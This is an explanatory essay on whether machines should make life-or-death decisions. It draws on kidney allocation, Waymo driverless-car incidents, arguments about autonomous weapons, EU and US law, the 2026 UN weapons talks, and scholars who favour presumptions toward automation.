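# Should machines make life-or-death decisions? The argument from organ allocation and self-driving cars

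## The question and the form of the argument

Whether machines should make life-or-death decisions is a question in applied ethics and in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It arises when a computer's output determines who gets a scarce treatment or how much danger a stranger on the road bears, and most sharply over weapons. Many people answer that a machine should never decide such things. The philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) note in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that the idea of AI choosing who survives horrifies many people, though they do not object in the same way to AI that diagnoses disease. Governments have taken a similar position. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. According to UNESCO New Zealand's summary, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*,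 states should not, "as a rule," cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

Critics reply that machines already make such decisions and that few people mind. Formulas rank patients for donated organs, and driverless cars carry passengers through streets where an error can kill. Some critics add that where a machine does better, leaving the decision to a human is what needs defending. Existing practice might show that a total ban is mistaken without showing that machines should be given any more of these decisions, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing these two claims.

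### A kidney at night and a child in the road

Some 94,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney at any time, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a donor dies and a kidney becomes available at 3 a.m. Staff enter the donor's blood type, body size and hospital into a national computer system that already holds the medical data of the people waiting. The computer removes the candidates whom this kidney would not suit and ranks the rest, for kidneys primarily by waiting time, according to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit whose system does the ranking, calls the resulting list a "match run" in *How we match organs*, and each donor and each organ has a unique one. The list can hold thousands of names, according to LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025).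 Nobody compares the patients with one another that night. The order follows a policy written by volunteer committees of doctors, patients, donor families and members of the public, and each patient's own transplant team accepts or declines the offer, according to UNOS's *Is it really a list?*.

Sometimes a person has to decide who gets an organ. A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg that he was woken at 3 a.m. by a call about a donor killed in a car crash, and had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. This is one anecdote, and the two philosophers use it to argue for computer help, but it shows how the choice can be made when there is no ranking.

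The other moment took place in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 in the morning on January 23, 2026. An empty car operated by Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a line of stopped vehicles near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of them and crossed quickly between it and the tall SUV in front. The car braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Both figures are the company's own, and the second comes from a model.

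The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation within the week. According to its opening document, the *ODI Resume* (2026), investigators want to know whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the hour and the children nearby. That question is largely about what happened before the car braked. The spot was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in a little over a second and a half. The decision that mattered most to the girl may have been the choice of speed, which the system made before she was in view. Most life-or-death decisions on the road are probably small choices about risk like this one, which nobody notices until someone steps out.

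### What "the machine decides" can mean

In kidney allocation, people wrote a rule and a computer applies it. A clerk with the policy, the data and enough time could work out the same ranking of patients by hand.

With the car, by contrast, no engineer wrote down what to do when a girl runs out from between those two vehicles. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part of a large model merges the input of cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser), and another part predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. The company trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it aims to let data "rather than brittle human priors"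 determine what is relevant in a scene. Written limits still apply, because a separate layer checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. But a trained system made the decision to brake at that instant, based on its own interpretation of the street.

A machine can also recommend while a person approves. Transplant offers include a step like this, since the team can decline a kidney, but the team judges only whether the kidney suits its patient and has no say in who comes next. Driverless cars have a similar step. On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No."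 The car then drove past the bus, and no crash followed.

Engineers and lawyers classify these arrangements by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* when a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* when the machine acts and no person can step in before the action takes effect. The labels fit single decisions better than whole machines. When the car braked in Santa Monica, the human was out of the loop, because there was no safety operator on board and the remote worker came in only after the impact, to call 911. Eleven days earlier, in front of the bus, a car from the same company had a human more or less in the loop, who got the decision wrong. In organ allocation, a person is in the loop for accepting the offer and at most on the loop for the order of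 the list, which takes effect unless staff depart from it.

These distinctions matter because the meaning of "decide" can change in the middle of an argument. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed by Conn (2017) for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked what decision an AI system could make that a human had not, in some sense, delegated to it. If people are still deciding when they delegate, a ban on machine decisions forbids nothing. If a computer makes a decision whenever it applies a rule, the ban covers the organ list and much ordinary hospital software. People who support a ban presumably mean something in between, a machine's judgment replacing a person's about whose life to protect.

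### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the critics' argument runs like this:

1. Under a universal ban, machines may make no decisions about life and death.
2. Organ ranking and driving include decisions about life and death, and machines make them.
3. People are right to accept this.
4. So the universal ban is false as stated.
5. Where machines do better than people at such decisions, requiring a human decision costs lives.
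6. So in those cases the presumption reverses, and whoever wants a human decision has to justify it.

Philosophy Talk's *Should Algorithms Decide?*, an essay from a radio program on philosophy, has the everyday version. Who would trust their life to an algorithm? Everyone who boards a plane, the essay answers, because computers basically run air traffic control. (That overstates things, since human controllers still direct aircraft, but the move is typical.)

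Steps 1 to 4 form an argument by counterexample. A single genuine exception refutes a rule containing "never", however odd or unrepresentative the exception is. A defender of the ban can dispute whether the exceptions are genuine. One reply is to deny step 2 for organs, on the grounds that the committees decided and the computer only does their arithmetic. Another is to deny step 3 and say that if the ban rules out driverless cars, we should reject driverless cars. That position is consistent, but if the cars turn out to be safer, it means accepting deaths they would have prevented.

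The organ list ranks identifiable people for a chance to live, but it follows a rule that humans wrote. The car acts on its own judgment, but in Santa Monica it was trying to hit nobody rather than choosing between people. Neither case is a plain instance of a machine using its own judgment to pick who lives. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines a closer case, in which an accident happens right in front of a self-driving car. The car must either brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. Whatever it does, it distributes danger among people, and no human has time to decide instead. Anyone who thinks such cars belong on the road has accepted that machines may make at least this kind of decision, which seems enough to defeat the ban as stated.

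The argument refutes only the ban as stated. A defender can exempt organ lists and cars and keep the ban everywhere else, and the phrase "as a rule" in the UNESCO text already allows exceptions. One can also accept step 4 and go no further. The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that he would not demand meaningful human control in everything, and that how much control is needed depends on the kind of decision.

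Steps 5 and 6 need more support. Step 5 is conditional, and we need crash rates and transplant records to tell whether machines do better anywhere. Conitzer writes that handing control back to an occupant who has not been following the road "is likely to do little good," which is a reason to expect that adding a person will sometimes be useless. He does not claim that the benefits of automation outweigh its drawbacks. Step 6 also depends on the unstated premise that the lives saved count for more than whatever else people want from a human decision, such as having someone to answer for it.

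Even with all of that in place, steps 5 and 6 cover only the decisions that machines have been shown to make better. Someone who wants to hand over a decision that no machine has yet made in practice has no record to cite, so they argue that it is similar to allocating kidneys or driving cars. This argument from analogy is a second inference, and a counterexample cannot establish its conclusion.

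### When an analogy carries over

An argument from analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and draws a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the form. The source resembles the target in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the sources are organ ranking and driving, and the further feature is that people may rightly leave individual cases to the machine. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and its support depends on what the resemblances are, not on how many there are. Bartha repeats an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same color as," said of swans, and "is congruent with," said of line segments, are logically alike. Each relation holds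 between a thing and itself, holds in both directions, and holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. Swans of one color are commonly found in groups, but nobody would infer from this that congruent line segments are too.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a useful way to see what has gone wrong. She set out the source and the target as two columns of a table, with matching features side by side. Horizontal relations are the similarities between the columns, and vertical relations connect features within a column, as a cause connects to its effect. Swans and line segments match horizontally, but nothing in the swan column connects the logic of "same color" to the flocking. Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal, and that no essential property of the source be known to be missing from the target. Bartha thinks her conditions are on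 the right track but too strict, partly because which properties are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. His own account has two tests. The first is that the source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the further feature. The second is that there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning that nothing the connection depends on is known to be absent from the target.

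Pricing a used car works this way. An owner can expect to sell her car for about what her neighbor got if the two cars match in year, make, mileage, condition, color and accident history, because those determine the price. A child seat in both cars doesn't strengthen the comparison, and a bad crash in only one car's history can spoil it even if everything else matches.

A series of British cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that reasoning about duties follows the same pattern. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, in part because she had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. But a court refused to apply it for a workman injured by a defective crane, since he had been able to inspect the crane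 and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but the chance to inspect mattered more than that likeness, because the lack of that chance was part of the reason for the duty.

Anyone who argues from organs and cars to a new decision has to say why it is acceptable to leave those two to a machine, and then check whether the same reason applies to the new case. The reasons differ. For organs, much of the reason seems to be that people settled the rule beforehand. Conitzer points out that in kidney exchanges, where incompatible pairs of patients and living donors swap donors, a policy set in advance lets outsiders look for bias and cannot be bribed. For cars, the reason is partly speed, partly an aim that hardly anyone disputes (do not hit people), and partly a record that Waymo puts at more than 200 million miles. Citing both precedents is not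 enough to justify a system that is as fast as the car but lacks the agreed aim and the record, or one that follows a published rule in a field where people cannot agree on what the rule should be.

Conitzer observes that when people use AI to act faster than a human could, nobody has a chance to review the decision first, so nothing inherently limits how bad the consequences can get. A bad decision by a self-driving car on a city street usually harms only the people near it, but one by an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, may cause wider harm.

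## The view that only people may decide who lives and who dies

The plainest statements of this view come from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told diplomats, "We cannot delegate life-or-death decisions to machines" (*Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*). A year later he extended the principle to high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, where "machines can inform, but humans must decide" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Taken literally, that rules out the kidney match run, since no human decides which patient comes first when a kidney becomes available.

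Others who hold this view would ban only some autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, would prohibit those that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict, and would restrict the rest. Its June 2026 briefing, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons." Warships already carry defenses that detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves, and the ICRC notes that these generally work in controlled settings against clearly defined objects. In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line," by which they meant machines targeting humans. As the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) pointed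 out, they did not call for a blanket ban either.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in Kahn (2022), states the narrower claim in absolute terms: "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life." Someone can agree with that and still accept organ formulas and driverless cars, because neither is designed to kill. The organ formula is harder to accept for those who agree with Guterres about healthcare. So it matters which of the two claims each argument supports.

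### Dying by a process that cannot grasp a life

Suppose a soldier is a lawful target, and an autonomous weapon kills him and harms nobody else. According to the dignity argument, he has still suffered a wrong beyond his death. The weapon matched signals such as heat, shape and speed to a stored "target profile," and nothing in that process recognized that it was about to end a life. Human Rights Watch objects that such machines lack the human capacity to "understand or respect the true value of a human life," and that they reduce people to data points. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, as saying, "Machines lack morality and mortality."

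Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, argues in *The machines must not choose who dies* that a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon is authorizing a system, which is different from choosing a death. Nobody has the particular victim in mind when the weapon kills him. If that is what makes the killing wrong, better sensors will not fix it, so the argument appeals to people who expect the machines to improve.

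A patient may miss out on a kidney because someone else has waited a few months longer. The computer processes her blood type, her body size and the date her wait began, but not what her life means to her. If treating a person as data is itself an indignity, she has suffered one, and so has everyone else on the match run who did not get the kidney.

In the early 1960s, a center in Seattle had far more patients with kidney failure than it could put on dialysis, and a committee made up mostly of laypeople chose among them. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that the members considered factors such as income, marital status, number of dependents and churchgoing. They knew what a life is, and they used that knowledge to grade lives. A patient they turned down had reason to think that her neighbors found her less worth saving, while a patient today whose kidney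 goes to someone who has waited longer has no such reason.

A defender of the dignity argument does not have to prefer the committee, though. The people who wrote the kidney policy, including patients and donor families, thought about what was at stake for those on the list, so the understanding that the argument requires entered the process earlier. This seems a fair answer, but it could also be given for weapons, because officers who understand what a life is can set a weapon's target profile in advance. To distinguish the two cases, the defender has to say that the kidney list distributes a chance to live and disease kills those who miss out, whereas an anti-personnel weapon is designed to find and kill people. That difference is real, but relying on it limits the argument to killing, rather than life-and-death decisions in general.

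The car in Santa Monica fits this reading. Its software presumably reduced the girl almost entirely to data, as a shape with a position and a likely path, and it did so to avoid hitting her. A human driver who brakes by reflex isn't thinking about the value of a child's life either. Conitzer's example of a car that must either brake hard or swerve fits less comfortably because the system shifts danger from one person to another, though still without the aim of killing anyone.

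Critics also doubt that the dignity objection applies only to autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018) observes that other weapons and technologies compromise human dignity, and that the concept is ambiguous. An artillery crew can kill people miles away whom it never sees. If those deaths are undignified, autonomous weapons did not introduce the problem, and if they are not, opponents of autonomous weapons need to explain why a machine's involvement makes the difference. Sharkey advises these opponents to use several objections rather than rely on dignity alone. There is also the question of what the potential victim would want. A civilian who could choose between attackers would presumably pick the one less likely to kill her by mistake, though whether a machine could ever be that attacker is a separate question.

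The best reply is that the wrong extends beyond an insult to the dead. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that dehumanization affects those who kill as well as those they kill. Organizations already make violence easier by authorizing it from above and making it routine, and autonomous weapons amplify both effects. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* similarly says that delegation diminishes the users' moral agency as well as the targets' dignity. On this account, the artillery crew's distance was already a reason for concern, and an autonomous weapon makes the same problem worse. This version is more persuasive, but it is partly a prediction about how soldiers and commanders will behave, so evidence could support or weaken it. The original argument was attractive because it didn't depend on such evidence.

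### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to the machine's act of killing rather than to what happens to the victim. In a 2015 article they imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country goes to war, justly, against a country where they live. He enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. His conduct looks the same as a decent soldier's, yet most people would think something was wrong with it and would rather send the decent soldier. They conclude that it matters morally why someone kills, even when the killing is permissible. A machine has no reasons of its own, good or bad, so even one that always chose the right target would not kill for the right reasons, as a good human soldier does.

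The three philosophers also argue that a robot cannot reproduce human moral judgment because no list of rules can capture it. This argument looks weaker against systems that learn from data than against ones that follow written rules. Their argument about reasons does not depend on this one, because it applies even to a machine that chooses as well as a person or better.

One possible objection is that the example of the racist soldier shows less than it seems to, because people are disturbed by his hatred, and a machine has none. A machine without motives may be more like a tool than a bad person. Another objection is that the reasons behind a machine's decision can be someone else's. The people who wrote the kidney policy gave weight to waiting time for the sake of fairness, and the computer applies that reasoning unchanged in every case. Perhaps a weapon can apply a commander's good reasons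 in the same way.

How far people's reasons carry over into a machine's decisions depends on the kind of machine. People who write a rule have in a sense already given their reasons for each result, but the link is much looser with a trained system like Waymo's. Yet hardly anyone would call the Waymo car's braking in Santa Monica morally deficient because the car had no concern for the girl. A pedestrian can demand that a driver take care not to hit her, and a machine can do that without feeling concern. Killing is different, at least to many people, because we judge a killing by its motive and rarely judge a stop at a crosswalk that way.

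Even where the argument works, it shows only that a machine's decision is worse in one respect. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do not show that this defect outweighs everything else, including a large number of lives. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer a human when other things are equal, but it does not establish that machines should never make these decisions.

### Mercy in the single case

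George Orwell recalled that while fighting in Spain he had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. No rule required Orwell to spare the man, but he held his fire because he couldn't see him as an enemy at that moment.

The case for human discretion is that a machine could follow the law perfectly and still fire when a person would not. Heyns made this case in a 2013 UN report, writing that decisions over life and death in armed conflict "may require compassion and intuition." He thought that humans at least might have these qualities and that robots definitely do not. Asaro makes a related argument that those who write a rule cannot foresee every case, so people need someone who can ask whether the rule fits theirs. He takes the right to due process to be essentially a right to question a rule and its application,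 and to appeal to a human being who can understand the appeal. Applying the law of war takes the same kind of judgment. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, a soldier has to work out what the person is doing and why.

The same freedom lets people do worse than the rule. A soldier who can spare a man without an official reason can also, in practice, shoot someone he has no good reason to shoot. Heyns noted that robots would not act out of revenge, panic, spite or fear.

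Mercy raises a further difficulty in organ allocation, because a doctor who moves a desperate patient up the kidney list takes the organ from another desperate patient who isn't in the room. Orwell's mercy harmed nobody that he could see, though the man may have shot someone later. The surgeon who had to choose among his own patients at 3 a.m. had exactly the discretion that this argument values, and it left him free to favor the ones he liked. Mercy is therefore a better reason for human control when the decision is whether to harm someone than when it is who gets something scarce. The question of mercy hardly arises when a car has a second or less to brake.

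### Errors that nobody foresaw

The argument from precaution does not depend on any claim about what machines can understand. Owuamanam compares autonomous weapons with poison, which he says states outlawed because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. In its June briefing, the ICRC likewise objects that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Heyns thought unpredictability especially likely when several autonomous systems interact. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* includes among the military objections the risk that failures cascade at machine speed.

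Some of the harm from using machines would not show up in a count of their mistakes. Heyns argued that a state that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily. Total deaths could then rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. Comparing humans and machines decision by decision misses this effect because it takes the number of decisions as given. The same could in principle happen with cars, if cheap driverless rides led people to travel much more.

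Precaution also explains why someone might want a flat prohibition while admitting that some individual uses would be harmless. The ICRC draws on its experience with landmines. Armies can in theory use anti-personnel mines lawfully, but the ICRC reports that in practice they overwhelmingly do not. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Conditions on use would do little to restrain those who ignore them. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use had spread, and the ICRC takes this as proof that acting early can work.

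The argument from precaution seems the best of the four for a firm rule against weapons that seek out and attack people. But it depends on how little we know about the machines' performance, so it weakens as we learn more. Driverless cars already have a long record on public roads, and anyone can study the results of organ allocation year by year. An autonomous weapon could build up a comparable record only by being used on people, against opponents who, as the ICRC points out, will try to deceive it. The argument can therefore consistently be very strong for weapons and fairly weak for kidney allocation. Precaution can also do harm, because keeping a human in charge prolongs the errors that humans make.

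### How far the law goes

A blanket human-in-the-loop rule would require a human to make every decision of a given kind, whatever the machine's record. Several laws appear at first to be such rules. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat, who wants people to have the last word on decisions that affect them, considers it perhaps the most sophisticated rights-based treatment of the subject.

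The right has three exceptions. An organization may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result after the decision is made. A fully automated decision that uses health data, which any organ list needs, also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European country could therefore probably let a computer rank transplant patients without any human decision if it passed a suitable law. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply when a human really decides. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it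 held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act is more relevant, because its list of "high-risk" systems includes those that prioritize patients in emergency care. Article 14 requires developers to build such systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. She does not have to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed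 delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle-approval rules and does not apply to purely military systems.

American states have gone further in some areas of healthcare. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, describes a new Washington State law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a patient a healthcare benefit. A 2025 Texas law prohibits any use of algorithms in denying benefits. These laws are the closest thing to blanket rules in civilian life, and they apply only to refusals. That makes sense for insurance, where a wrong refusal may lead to a death and a wrong approval mostly costs money. In organ allocation, approval isn't the safer choice, because offering a kidney to one patient means passing over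 another.

Other states ask for much less. Khan cites a Virginia law of 2025 that requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, and a Kentucky law under which the need for human review of public-sector decisions depends on the risk and the use. Under some bills, any human review of a document frees a business from having to disclose that it used AI, so even a glance can serve as an escape clause. (Whether more serious review makes decisions more accurate is a separate matter.)

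California's legislature tried to apply the principle to roads. In 2023 and 2024 it passed bills requiring a trained human safety operator in driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters union supported the bills, partly for safety and partly to protect drivers' jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2023 he called the bill unnecessary because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could already regulate such trucks and suspend or revoke permits, and he promised a process to address the effects on employment. He gave much the same reason for his second veto. The vetoes are weak evidence that California rejected the principle, because Newsom's argument was about who should write the rules, and the department remained free to require a human on board if it saw a need.

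### The weapons talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for about 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which bans blinding lasers. According to Owuamanam, the UN General Assembly backed new rules by 166 votes to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

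By the summer of 2026, the group of governmental experts had a draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered to the group, lists the draft's provisions on human judgment and control. A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, and its use would be limited by type of target, area, duration and number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and someone would be able to deactivate the system. A weapon could meet all these conditions and still choose its own targets within the limits, without a person approving each strike. This is delegation, in which a machine settles individual cases under aims and limits that people have set. Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the text in that form or a stronger one.

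The draft did not prohibit weapons that target people, either. The ICRC wanted to add a ban on any system triggered by a person's presence or proximity, and to limit other systems to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. Human Rights Watch also wanted to prohibit weapons that target people, but was willing to leave this for the negotiations. The version the experts adopted in September was weaker in other respects. It lacked key provisions on traceability, predictability and reliability, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a German news report.

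The review conference ran from November 16 to the early hours of Saturday, November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, which ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) identifies as the main reason for the deadlock. According to WFTV, the United States and Russia took this position because they wanted more freedom to develop such weapons. Russia also raised procedural objections that forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the United States asked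 for five more years of talks.

The states compromised on a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they chose that word because some delegations would not accept "negotiate," as the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters. A group of government experts will work out the instrument by 2028 and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Germany's foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but did not rule out supporting another mandate that could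 win consensus.

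## The view that people should give way once machines do better

Robert Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons, but he thinks people should stop driving once driverless cars are safer. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), he and Mark Howard, both philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars pose less danger to other people than human drivers do, they argue, it is wrong for people to drive, and the law should eventually forbid it.

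Others had already predicted a ban. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2015, "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine," according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?* (2015). Sparrow and Howard supplied an argument for one, which runs roughly like this:

1. People may take large risks with their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to impose risks on others who have not agreed to them.
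2. Anyone who drives imposes such a risk on pedestrians, passengers and people in other cars.
3. The public accepts this risk only as far as it is necessary for the benefits of motor travel.
4. Once driverless cars provide the same benefits with less risk to others, the extra risk from a human driver is unnecessary.
5. So a person who takes the wheel then wrongs the people she endangers.

Drunk driving illustrates the third and fourth steps. A drunk driver usually gets home without hitting anyone, but most people want the law to punish her anyway, because she could have made the same trip with less danger to others. If the driverless car sets the standard for sobriety, a human driver is like a driverless car with impaired software, which nobody would let a company put on the road.

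The argument depends on the danger to third parties, not the total number of deaths. Sparrow and Howard note that driverless cars should reduce deaths partly by moving people who travel alone into the back seat. That gives governments a reason to promote the cars, but it can't show that someone who prefers the front seat wrongs anybody else. So the total number of crashes or deaths prevented doesn't settle whether driving has become wrong. One would need the figure for passengers and people outside the car.

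The comparison with drunkenness is stronger when the safety gap between the driverless car and the average driver is larger. If the car does 10 percent less harm to others, the average driver does about 11 percent more harm than the car. Sober drivers surely differ from one another by more than that, and people don't liken the slightly worse ones to drunk drivers. If the car does 90 percent less harm, the average driver does ten times as much harm as the car, and the comparison seems fair.

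The third step is the weakest. Governments could save many lives by requiring speed limiters in cars, but the public has shown little support for this, so people evidently tolerate some danger that travel does not require. Sparrow and Howard reply that drivers see a limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement, and will therefore have less sympathy for anyone who refuses a driverless car. This is a prediction about public opinion, but the moral argument against human driving also seems to apply to driving without a limiter, and a consistent supporter should probably accept that.

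Many philosophers would resist this conclusion. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* points out that they usually treat driving as a clear example of a risk that people may impose, and would reject a theory that forbade it. But they formed that view when there was no safer way to get the same benefits, and Sparrow and Howard's argument starts from the possibility that this will change.

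### Comparing the machine with the alternative

Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, thinks much of the resistance to machines is bias. In *Robophobia* (2022), he collects evidence that people hold machines to higher standards than humans, judge machines more harshly for their mistakes and often prefer a human even when they know the machine is more accurate. He would judge a machine by whether it does better than whoever would otherwise decide.

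One of his examples comes from his own state. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests. Human drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1,010 people in Arizona that year, and the governor made no special announcement about those. The contrast proves less than Woods suggests. Uber's test cars had driven a tiny fraction of the miles that Arizona's drivers had, so one death may have meant a much worse rate. (The car also had a human test driver, who failed to step in.)

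Woods distinguishes private choices from public ones. A patient who picks a less effective human surgeon over a robot bears most of the risk herself, but someone who insists on driving because he distrusts the machine puts everyone he passes at risk. Sparrow and Howard make the same distinction for cars, and Woods applies it to machine decisions in general. He thinks purely private cases are rare, since even a litigant who wants a slower human process makes other people pay for the judge's time.

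At present, advocates of a machine must make the case for it before it replaces a surgeon or a taxi driver. Woods's boldest proposal is to presume that the machine should do the job unless someone shows that a human would be fairer, safer or more effective. A motor vehicle department might license automated drivers by default and require people to apply for a non-standard license. He takes the idea from organ donation, where far more people donate when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in.

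The critics would reverse the presumption only where machines do better. Woods goes further, because his presumption could favor a machine before anyone had shown that it does better. He would even allow cars that are 20 percent worse than human drivers if they could be expected to improve quickly, whereas Sparrow and Howard say that selling such cars would be unethical.

Woods does not trust machines in every case, though. He warns that people sometimes rely on them too much, and that a company whose algorithm works well may gain too much power over those who depend on it. He also thinks "better" needs a definition, since a car that never exceeded 5 mph might be very safe, but nobody would use it.

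In *Automation Rights* (2024), Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, proposes a legal right to demand AI-based technology, and a duty to deploy it, wherever it outperforms people. In some circumstances the law would prohibit human intervention. She observes that lawmakers have produced hundreds of measures to restrict AI and virtually none to require it. Article 22 of the EU's privacy law lets people refuse a purely automated decision, whereas Lobel's right would presumably let a patient insist on an automated diagnosis if it was more accurate than a doctor's.

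To find out where machines outperform people, she would compare the two on six axes:

- how well each achieves the desired outcome, including accuracy, consistency, safety and speed
- how far each can expand to serve more people
- how opaque or explainable its decisions are
- how easily others can detect and trace its failures
- how much it is likely to learn and improve
- how the law assigns liability for its errors

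The list is useful because it applies to people as well as machines. The surgeon who had to choose a kidney patient at 3 a.m. might struggle to explain his choice, while anyone with the policy and the data can recalculate a match run. A trained driving system is harder to explain, but the company can correct a fault in every car at once. Lobel does not say how to weigh the six axes when they conflict. If a diagnostic system is more accurate than a doctor but its failures are harder to trace, a court could use her list to identify the conflict but not to decide whether the duty applies.

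Lobel's best precedent comes from aviation. Under rules on reduced vertical separation, aircraft may fly as little as 1,000 feet above or below one another if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel calls this a humans-out-of-the-loop rule. It shows that the law can require automation where lives depend on precision, but holding an altitude is a narrow task with one measurable goal. The pilots are also still in the cockpit and can take over, so they are on the loop rather than out of it.

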